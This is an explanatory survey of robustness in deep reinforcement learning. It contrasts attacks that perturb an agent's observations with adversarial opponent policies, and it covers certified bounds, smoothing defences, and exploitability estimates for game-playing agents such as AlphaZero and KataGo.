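# Why robustness to perturbed observations does not guarantee robustness to opposing agents

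## Altering what an agent sees and acting against it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have used it to control robots and to play board games and video games at a superhuman level, and researchers are trying it in driving, negotiation and automated trading. An agent that does well in ordinary conditions may fail badly when someone tries to make it fail. Its robustness is how well its performance holds up, which depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker might tamper with the agent's sensor readings, or might leave them alone and act in the same world, as a rival player, driver or trader would.

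### States, policies and returns

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on the field's key concepts, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may leave things out. In the video game Pong, where each side moves a paddle to hit a ball back, the state includes the positions and velocities of the ball and both paddles. The observation may be only the picture on the screen. One picture does not show which way the ball is travelling, so Pong programs often use the last few frames together. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, such as moving the paddle up. The environment then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number such as +1 for winning a point or −1 for losing one.

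A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It may always give the same action in the same situation, or it may give probabilities from which the action is drawn at random. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. Technical writing usually describes the policy as acting on the state s even when the agent has only an observation, and OpenAI warns newcomers about this. The shorthand does little harm in ordinary tasks, but it matters here because an attack on observations works by making what the agent observes differ from the actual state.

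The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when play never ends. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. "Expected" means averaged over the situations that chance and the environment produce, so a policy can have a very high expected return and still do terribly in the worst case.

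### Adding an opponent

The Markov decision process used so far has one decision-maker, and the next state depends only on the current state and that agent's action. A Markov game, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in the early 1950s, has several decision-makers. In the two-player version, each player has its own set of actions and its own reward. If the trained agent takes action a in state s while its opponent takes action b, a transition function T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of the next state. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. From here on, the victim is the trained agent whose robustness is at issue, and the adversary is whoever tries to make it do badly.

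Rock-paper-scissors, with one state and three actions, is the smallest useful example. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, averaging +1/4. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −1/4. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against a given fixed policy.

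A victim that plays each action a third of the time averages 0 against everybody, and no other policy guarantees as much. That guaranteed score is the minimax value of the game. Writing V(π, α) for the victim's expected return when it plays π and the opponent plays α, the definition is:

minimax value = max over π of [ min over α of V(π, α) ]

The inner minimum gives each policy's score against its most damaging opponent, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that score is highest. This highest score is the minimax value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many options, the opponent can also keep the victim from scoring more than this. Some games with infinitely many options have no such value. A policy's exploitability is how far its worst-case score falls below the minimax value. The rock-heavy player's exploitability is 1/4.

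A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each of which is a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with equal probability. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that no adversary could exploit a victim that plays its half of an equilibrium in a zero-sum game. But that victim may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium policy only breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round.

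### Two threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and what it knows. In the first of the two compared here, an observation attack, the adversary alters the victim's input between the sensor and the policy but leaves the true state of the world unchanged. The perturbation set B(s) contains the false observations that the attacker may substitute in state s, often all inputs within some small distance ε of the true one. In the second, the adversary controls another player in the shared environment. That player follows an adversarial policy, which is trained to make one particular victim fail and uses only moves open to any player in that position.

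| | Observation attack | Adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses | a false observation s̃ | an action b |
| Limit on the choice | s̃ must lie in B(s) | b must be a legal move |
| The victim draws its action a from | π(s̃) | π(s) |
| The next state comes from | T(s, a) | T(s, a, b) |

The symbol b in the last row marks the most important difference. An observation attack affects the world only through the victim's mistaken action, whereas an opponent's move changes the world directly, and the victim then receives an unaltered observation of the result.

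Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), argue that real attackers, like opposing agents, can usually change what a victim observes only through their own actions. Pedestrians and other drivers can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving in front of it, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, an attacker in a financial market can send orders to an exchange, which will appear in the victim's data feed, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders. The argument seems right for outsiders. It applies less to someone who has broken into the car's software or the trading firm's network, for whom the observation attack is the realistic model.

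Driving is also a slightly awkward example because it is not a zero-sum game. Gleave and colleagues concede that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a largely cooperative setting like this. They therefore ran their tests on zero-sum games, where the minimax value gives a clear standard for how well a victim should do.

Attackers also differ in what they know: a white-box attacker has the victim's weights, and a black-box attacker does not. The adversary that Gleave and colleagues study is black-box. It can play against the victim as often as it likes, but it can only observe the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues also hold the victim fixed, reasoning that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining introduces no new faults. When π is fixed, the victim is part of the environment, and the two-player game becomes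 a Markov decision process with the adversary as its only decision-maker. Finding a best response is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

### From altered images to hostile players

Observation attacks came out of research on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, a person can hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals, but AlexNet, a leading classifier of the period, labelled every one an ostrich.

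Adversarial examples computed against one network can also fool another, which is called transfer. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues computed alterations against one network and fed the altered digits to a smaller one, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Random noise of a somewhat larger size caused the smaller network no errors. Because of transfer, an attacker can develop an attack using a substitute network they built, without access to the real target.

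The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the cost, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the cost. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction, and η is the resulting alteration to the whole image. Such tiny changes suffice because their effects add up. In a model that only multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results, the alteration shifts the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues argue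 that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows the method's best-known example, a picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues got one of their networks to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training a network of the same kind on both altered and clean images reduced the figure to 17.9%, although that network remained very confident in its remaining mistakes. Research on the phenomenon continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which studies the type of network most closely associated with images.

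In 2017 two groups independently applied the fast gradient sign method to policies. The method normally uses an image's correct label, but a game-playing agent is not given the correct action for each frame. Both groups therefore used the policy's own preferred action as the label and altered the screen to push the policy away from it. This assumes that the policy already plays well, as theirs did.

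In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three learning algorithms to train agents for each of four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then attacked the agents. The input was the last four screens in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Altering every pixel by ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image file can't record a change that small, so saving the altered frame would restore the original.

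Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total amount of change on a few pixels. At ε = 0.001 the total is about 28, enough to turn some 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. These concentrated attacks did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the best attack was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. Attacks prepared on a substitute policy were weaker than attacks with access to the victim's weights, and weaker still if a different algorithm had trained the substitute, but they still lowered scores considerably in most games. Huang and colleagues averaged each result over only ten runs, but the damage appeared in every pairing of game and algorithm. Agents trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

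Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested only Pong and one training algorithm. Their agent withstood random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, but much smaller computed alterations succeeded. They also studied when to alter frames, a question that has no counterpart in image classification. Altering every tenth frame achieved little. Altering only frames where the agent's own value estimate was high, meaning that it was close to winning a point, worked much better with about the same number of alterations, roughly 120 per episode against 125. After retraining on altered screens, the agent withstood the same method of attack, even at strengths not used in retraining. Kos and Song presented this result as preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed.

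Pong has an opponent, a computer-controlled paddle, but neither group changed how that paddle played. Both altered only the pixels the agent saw. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues asked whether an adversary that could not alter pixels might produce the same effect through its behaviour alone, by moving its body in ways that the victim would observe accurately but respond to badly. They looked for such behaviour in contests between simulated robots.

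Suppose developers have trained a victim to withstand observation attacks, so that it acts well whichever false observation from B(s) an attacker shows it. Will the victim also withstand an opponent who falsifies nothing but plays in a way the victim has not met before? Conversely, does robustness to every opponent give a victim any protection against false observations? If neither kind of robustness brings the other, developers need to know what training does make an agent safe against opponents, and how much that training costs.

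## Robustness to perturbed observations

An agent that withstands observation attacks may do so only for certain false observations and certain attackers, and sometimes only for the attacks that researchers tried. Whether its robustness extends to opposing agents depends on these limits. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides a formal model for stating them.

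### The state-adversarial model

Their example is a car that finds its position by GPS. If the reading is a few metres off, the car may turn into a wall.

The state-adversarial Markov decision process adds B to the states, actions, rewards, transition function T and discount factor γ of an ordinary Markov decision process. B gives each state s a perturbation set B(s). For the car, B(s) might contain every position within five metres of the true one. The adversary ν is a rule that picks one false observation s̃ from B(s) for each state s. The victim draws its action from π(s̃), while the next state and the reward depend on the true s.

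Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. Against a fixed victim without memory, the adversary loses nothing by this. Finding the most damaging ν is then an ordinary Markov decision process, just as it is for a hostile player facing a frozen victim. Here the adversary's actions are the false observations in B(s), and its reward is the victim's with the sign reversed. The victim's value under the worst adversary, written Ṽ, satisfies this equation:

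Ṽ(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of the average of [ r + γṼ(s′) ], with a drawn from π(s̃) and s′ from T(s, a)

Starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly solves it if the problem is small enough to list all its states.

Choosing a good policy is harder than evaluating one. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that is optimal from every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues prove that both facts can fail under observation attacks, using an example with three states, two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.99. The adversary may show the agent any state in place of any other. In state 1, action 2 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent within those two states. The other choices give no reward.

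Without an attack, a policy that always picks the rewarded action receives 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An adversary can reduce this to 0 by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state, so that it always picks the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a value of only 50 without an attack, but it keeps that value from every state under attack because its choices don't depend on what it observes. No deterministic policy does as well under attack from all three states.

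The coin toss is not the best policy from every state either. A policy that always takes action 1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3, and 0 from state 1. Any policy that matches that 100 must also take action 1 whatever it sees, because the adversary could show it anything. Such a policy earns 0 from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. No policy is best from every state, so a designer has to decide which starting states matter most. The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation, and one that remembers earlier observations might do better.

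### How much value an attack can take away

The loss depends on how much the victim's actions change when its observations do. Zhang and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the two probabilities. If a policy brakes with probability 0.7 on the true reading and 0.6 on a false one, and otherwise steers, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest such distance over all states s and all s̃ in B(s), and let R_max be the largest reward in absolute size. The theorem is that, for every state s,

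V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · D

where V is the value without an attack. The constant in the paper is α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max, and it is slightly too small. Zhang and colleagues derive it from a theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, whose first term contains a factor 1/(1 − γ). They leave this factor out. With it restored, the constant is:

α = 2·R_max / (1 − γ)²

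A more direct argument gives the same constant. At each step, a false observation makes the victim choose differently with probability at most D. One different choice lowers the victim's return by at most 2·R_max/(1 − γ), the difference between getting the highest possible reward forever and getting the lowest. This can happen at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). The bound is the product of these three quantities.

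A small case shows that the correction matters. Let γ be 0.5. A victim in a good state earns +1 per step and, if it reads its sensors correctly, stays there forever, for a value of 2. A false reading gives it a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a bad state, which pays −1 at that step and at every later one, for a value of −2. So D is 0.01, and the value under attack solves

Ṽ = 0.99·(1 + 0.5·Ṽ) + 0.01·(−2)

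which gives Ṽ ≈ 1.921 and a loss of about 0.079. The printed constant allows a loss of at most 0.06, which is wrong. The corrected one allows 0.08. The error is largest at γ = 0.5, where the printed constant is a quarter too low, and at γ = 0.99 it is only about 1%.

The looseness of the bound is a bigger practical problem than the slip. No victim can lose more than 2·R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if D is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this means every false observation must shift less than one percentage point of probability between actions. For a deterministic victim, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is informative only if no false observation changes the victim's action. Within those limits, the guarantee covers every attacker confined to B(s), including one who has the victim's weights, but not a player who changes the world itself. For most trained agents, the bound is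 more useful as a reason to keep D small than as a certificate of robustness.

### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a training method. For agents with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, they used PPO, a common training algorithm. The policy network computes a preferred action μ(s), and the agent adds some random noise to it. The modified training goes as follows:

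1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits.
2. For each state s, search B(s) for the false observation s̃ whose preferred action μ(s̃) is furthest from μ(s).
3. Square that distance, scale it by the policy's noise, and add it to the training loss with a weight κ.
4. Update the network and start again.

The gradient is zero at the starting point s̃ = s, so the search in step 2 can't simply follow it. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds random noise to the search. The other, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on how much the action can change for any observation in B(s), and training reduces that limit. DQN agents estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate. For these agents, the penalty applies when a false observation would bring another action's estimate close to or above the top one.

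The theorem needs D to be small in every state, but training penalises only the states that the agent visits, so a low penalty does not guarantee that D is small elsewhere. Convex relaxation can prove, for an individual state, that no observation in B(s) would change the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every frame of their Pong test games, with alterations of up to 1/255 per pixel, which guarantees a score of 21 in those games. An ordinary DQN agent's score fell from 21 to −21 under attack. In RoadRunner, a busier game, Zhang and colleagues could prove it for only 47.5% of the actions.

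The robot results come without such proofs. Humanoid, a simulated figure that learns to walk, receives an observation of 376 numbers. An ordinary PPO agent scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest attack Zhang and colleagues found. An agent trained with the penalty scored 6,624 and 6,074. The penalty helped less with Hopper, a one-legged robot. It raised the score under the strongest attack from about 730 to 1,400, still well below the normal score of about 3,500.

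These results also show that a weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. An older attack, which relied on value estimates left over from training, did not hurt the ordinary Humanoid agent. Zhang and colleagues then tried two attacks of their own. One searched for the false observation that would most change the agent's action, and it cut the score to 1,140. The other used a freshly trained estimate of the agent's action values and cut the score to 1,036. Combining the two produced the score of 884.

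Kos and Song reported early success with a simpler defence, retraining on altered screens, but it mostly failed in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A Pong agent that saw attacks on half its training frames still lost 21–0, and a Humanoid agent attacked in half its training steps scored only 234 even when it was not under attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the strength of training attacks is hard to set. In a classifier each altered image is a separate problem, but in reinforcement learning the effects of false observations build up over an episode. Attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable, leaving the agent nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak add little robustness.

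### Training with a learned observation adversary

A policy can be vulnerable to perturbed observations even if it doesn't use a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, computed an exactly optimal policy for a small grid with a goal and several traps, storing the action for each square in a table. When an adversary reported a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. Methods that make a network smoother would not prevent this failure, since the policy is a table.

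Memory helps the victim if the adversary's rule is fixed. The victim cannot work out where it is from one observation, but it can narrow down its location from a series of observations and actions. Its problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which good play generally depends on the past. Zhang and colleagues ran a solver for such problems on the grid and obtained a policy with eight memory states that reached the goal almost as reliably as if there were no adversary.

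Solvers of this kind cannot handle simulated robots, so Zhang and colleagues alternated between training two networks, a victim and an adversary. They held the adversary fixed while the victim learned to earn reward from false observations, then held the victim fixed while the adversary learned to reduce that reward. The adversary's network takes the true state as input and outputs an alteration, which the program trims to fit B(s). The victim's network is an LSTM, which has memory. The attack is black-box, since training the adversary requires only running the victim and observing the results.

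The learned adversary was stronger than any earlier attack. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the best earlier attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 7,117 to 489 by making the robot barely move. The learned adversary cut it to −660 by making the robot run backwards. The table gives average scores for HalfCheetah and for Ant, a four-legged robot. "Worst" is the lowest score under six types of attack, which together included hundreds of adversaries.

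| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating, with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The penalty alone reduced the normal score on HalfCheetah by about half. The combination was more robust and reduced it by only about 13%, but required extra computation to train a second network. Memory did not help without adversarial training, and an ordinary agent with an LSTM scored −886 on HalfCheetah under attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

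Alternating training gives no guarantee. The worst scores in the table are only the worst found so far, and a better adversary might push them lower. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how a search can miss the worst case, using a grid in which the routes to the goal and to the worst outcome both go right at the same junction. An attack that pushes the victim away from its preferred action at every step never lets it go right there, so it never causes the worst outcome. Their own attack first trains a policy to earn as little as possible, then alters observations so that the victim imitates that policy. An agent that has passed tests against only the first kind of attack may still be fragile.

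### Certified lower bounds on reward

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought it infeasible to guarantee a minimum reward for most tasks, because the dynamics are too complex to analyse. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides such a guarantee without analysing the dynamics. Its method adapts randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every observation before acting on it.

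The noise limits what an attacker can achieve. If the attacker shifts the observations by much less than σ, the noisy observations with and without the attack look statistically alike, and no policy can behave very differently on two inputs that it can hardly tell apart. Suppose that without an attack the noisy agent reaches some target score with probability p. Under any attack of total size ε over the episode, it still reaches the target with probability at least

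Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If p is 0.9 and ε is half of σ, the guaranteed probability is about 0.78. If ε equals σ, it is about 0.61. Applying the formula to many target scores gives a lower bound on the average reward.

The attacker may know the policy and adapt each alteration to everything that has happened so far in the episode. This required a new proof, because the older theory dealt with single images. The resulting bound holds for any policy and environment, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi show that no one can improve it without further assumptions about the task. In their experiments, smoothed policies earned more reward in the worst case than undefended ones.

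The guarantee covers only attacks of total size up to ε, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared alterations in the episode. An attacker who alters the observations equally at each of 400 steps can therefore change each one by at most ε/20. The guarantee also applies only to the agent with noise added, so an operator who removes the noise to improve performance loses it.

Other smoothing methods give different or tighter bounds. *CROP* (2021) bounds the average or a chosen percentile of the reward by adding noise along the whole episode, and gives an absolute minimum by smoothing the decision in each state separately. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter bounds than Kumar, Levine and Feizi did, especially in the Atari game Freeway when the attack budget is large. Its experiments show that raising σ makes a policy more robust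 up to a point, after which the noise itself lowers the reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to agents whose objective gives weight to bad outcomes as well as to the average.

The noise can substantially reduce performance. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied simulated robots that must reach their goals on a shared grid. Without any attack, about 95% of the robots arrived, but with smoothing at σ = 0.10, only about 65% did. Ahmed therefore used the certificates only to compare training methods and deployed the policies without the noise.

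*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses image-generating models to create false observations, cites several other approaches to robustness. Some use network architectures that limit how fast the output can change with the input. Others train the agent on estimates of its worst case without running any attack, or have it track which true states could lie behind what it observes. Published scores can't be used to rank these methods because the tasks, perturbation sets and attacks differ too much between papers.

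### Teams with altered observations

When several agents act together, one false observation can hurt the whole team. A robot that turns the wrong way blocks its neighbour, which then blocks others. Han and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extended the model of Zhang and colleagues to Markov games in which adversaries alter what each agent sees. As in the earlier model, there may be no optimal policy. There may also be no Nash equilibrium that takes the attacks into account. Han and colleagues instead seek a policy that maximises the worst-case expected value, and they prove that one always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm for learning such policies outperformed earlier methods under attack in their experiments.

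In *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied four existing defences to QMIX, which trains a team on a shared estimate of its joint value but lets each member act on its own observation. They tested teams in small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with attacks that altered every team member's observations at every step. The team without the defences won at least 98% of its games when it was not attacked, but between 0% and 5% against the fast gradient sign method.

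Alternating training transferred badly to settings with several agents to attack. The adversary has far more numbers to choose at each step, and its training became unstable. On one map, the resulting team won 90% of its games without an attack and 2% or fewer under each of the attacks. The most successful defence was a variant called PA-AD, in which the adversary chooses only which wrong action each agent should be led to take, and a gradient method computes how to alter the observations. Teams trained this way won at least 90% of their games under every attack tested. Simple training on gradient attacks did nearly as well, with at least 77%. The defended teams trained for about twice as many steps as the ordinary one, and each figure comes from only 32 games.

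Ahmed's defence for path-finding robots, from 2026, combines several of these methods. Four robots move on an 8-by-8 grid, all of them run copies of the same policy, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The recipe has five parts:

- In each batch of training data, Ahmed alters about 30% of the observations, using attacks computed against a frozen copy of the original policy. When the attacks followed the policy as it learned, it soon stopped exploring.
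- The smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues discourages changes of action under the worst alteration.
- A cheaper penalty does the same for random alterations.
- Ahmed tests versions saved during training under attack and keeps the one that does best, rather than the one that does best on clean observations.
- A final round of training rewards actions that stay the same under Gaussian noise.

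Ahmed tested the policies in 21 attack settings. In the worst, the original policy brought 2.5% of robots to their goals. The first four parts of the recipe raised this to 59.2% and the full recipe to 77.5%, with success on clean observations still at about 95%. Ahmed also tried a different order, training a finished policy for stability under noise on another policy's recorded episodes. The resulting policy had the largest certificate of all, but its success on clean observations fell to 57.5%, because it had learned to be stable in situations that it no longer met once it chose its own actions.

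The jump from 2.5% probably overstates the gain. That figure comes from a single-step attack with ε = 0.20. At the same ε, the original policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time against a normally more powerful attack that takes ten smaller steps from five different starting points. The full recipe raised this to 82.5%. Average success over all 21 settings, a fairer measure, rose from 73.3% to 94.8%. Ahmed has not tested larger maps or teams.

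In all of these team experiments, the other agents still follow the same policies as in training. The enemy units in the StarCraft battles run the game's built-in program, and all four robots on the grid run the policy they learned together. A false reading may send one robot into another's path, but no robot tries to block another. Ahmed treats the hostile policies of Gleave and colleagues as a different threat, and the recipe does not defend against them.

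## Robustness to an opponent

An opposing agent can use any strategy the rules of the game allow, so the natural measure of robustness is the victim's average score against the opponent that harms it most. Exploitability is the difference between that score and the minimax value.

### Calculating exploitability

Write v* for the minimax value and, as before, V(π, α) for the victim's expected return when it plays π against α. Then

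exploitability(π) = v* − min over α of V(π, α)

This is never negative, because no policy can guarantee more than v*.

In rock-paper-scissors both players choose at the same moment, so an opponent may know the victim's probabilities but not its next move. Suppose the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average score is p − s against an opponent who always plays rock, s − r against one who always plays paper, and r − p against one who always plays scissors. Against an opponent who mixes moves, the victim's average score is a weighted average of these three, which can't be lower than the lowest of them, so mixed opponents don't need a separate check. Since v* is 0, the exploitability is the lowest of the three scores with its sign reversed.

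| Victim's probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal mix in the last row is the victim's half of the Nash equilibrium. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game. If π* and α* are in equilibrium, α* is a best response to π*, so V(π*, α*) is the lowest score π* can receive. π* is also a best response to α*, so no other policy scores higher than this against α*, and therefore no other policy can guarantee more. The guaranteed score of π* is thus the minimax value, and its exploitability is zero.

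### Why winning often is not enough

Against someone who always plays rock, always playing paper wins every round, while the equal mix only breaks even on average. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and the equal mix has an exploitability of 0. Results against known opponents can therefore rank two players in the wrong order. The victim's score against any one opponent is an upper bound on its guaranteed score, because the worst possible opponent does at least as much damage. A long run of wins keeps that bound high but doesn't measure how far below it the guaranteed score lies.

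Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that developers usually judge game-playing agents by their records against other players, which depend on the assumed population of opponents. Rating systems such as Elo, which turn wins and losses into one number per player, also cannot represent non-transitive results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Timbers and colleagues add that an agent trained by playing against itself has met only a certain range of play. An opponent can take the game outside that range with legal moves, either deliberately or by playing badly.

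### Estimating exploitability with a trained attacker

Calculating exploitability exactly can require going through every possible course of the game. Researchers have calculated it for two-player Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The version with free bet sizes has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, far too many for any computer to go through.

The alternative is to freeze the victim, as Gleave and colleagues did, and train an attacker against it by ordinary reinforcement learning. If α′ is the attacker that comes out of training, the worst possible opponent is at least as damaging as α′, so

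v* − V(π, α′) ≤ exploitability(π)

The attacker's success gives a lower bound on exploitability, which may be far below the true value if the attacker is weak. Poker researchers had already used one such method, local best response, which looks a few moves ahead and uses a hand-written rule to estimate the value of later play. Its estimates depend heavily on the set-up. Against one fixed policy, changing only the bet sizes that the attacker considered moved the estimate from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.

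Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that needs no knowledge specific to one game. Theirs, approximate best response, builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that proposes moves and predicts the result, and it uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. In that search it assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does. The approximate best response replaces this assumption with the victim's actual policy. To choose a move, the attacker does the following:

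1. It starts from the current position. In a card game, it also draws a possible hand for the victim, with each hand weighted by how well it fits the victim's play so far.
2. It follows a line of play. On its own turns it picks moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried, and on the victim's turns it takes the move from the victim's policy.
3. When it reaches a new position, it adds the position to the search tree and estimates the result with its own network. If the game is over, it uses the actual result.
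4. It repeats this many times, then picks a move based on how often the search tried each one.

Training adjusts the attacker's network to predict these counts and the final results of the games.

The method requires more access than the black-box attack of Gleave and colleagues, because the attacker must be able to query the victim's move in any position the attacker chooses. An attacker that can only watch the victim play could train a model to imitate the victim and search with that model instead. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the attacker's results against the real victim still give a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

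Timbers and colleagues first checked the method in games where they knew the exact exploitability of the policies. Against approximate equilibrium policies in seven small games, it found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true exploitability. Against a player who acts at random in fixed-bet hold'em, it found about 90%, while local best response found 65%.

A test against Slumbot, a strong no-limit hold'em program, shows that an estimate of exploitability can be far too low. The new attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response had earlier won 4,020 from the original program, once researchers stopped it from raising before the third round of betting. A player who folded every hand would lose only 750. If the reconstruction is faithful, the new method found less than a third of Slumbot's exploitability.

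In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two AlphaZero agents that differed only in how they had learned to predict results. Each agent's search examined 800 positions per move. When the two played each other, the weaker agent won only 23.25% of the games. But the attacker won about 20% of its games against the weaker agent and about 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that a developer who chose between the agents by their head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable one.

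The conclusion is plausible, but these two figures don't establish it. If the players take Black and White equally often, any policy wins half its games against a copy of itself, so a best response must win at least half. Win rates of 20% and 40% are below that, so they are only lower bounds on the best-response win rates, and we can't tell from them which of the two true rates is larger.

Timbers and colleagues obtained much stronger evidence by changing the attacker's training. They let it practise against AlphaZero with 1 visit per move, then 10, and so on up to 800, and report that its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Even 65% shows a weakness. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and each side plays each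 colour equally often, it means an exploitability of at least 0.3 out of a maximum of 1.

### What a failed attack shows

Before that change, AlphaZero would have looked fairly safe. A failed attack shows that one training method, with one budget and one starting point, did not find a policy that beats the victim, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how exploitable the victim is.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeatedly found this in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its developer had trained newer versions on positions from a known attack, and the original attacker no longer won any games. After some further training against the new version, the attacker won 92% of its games.

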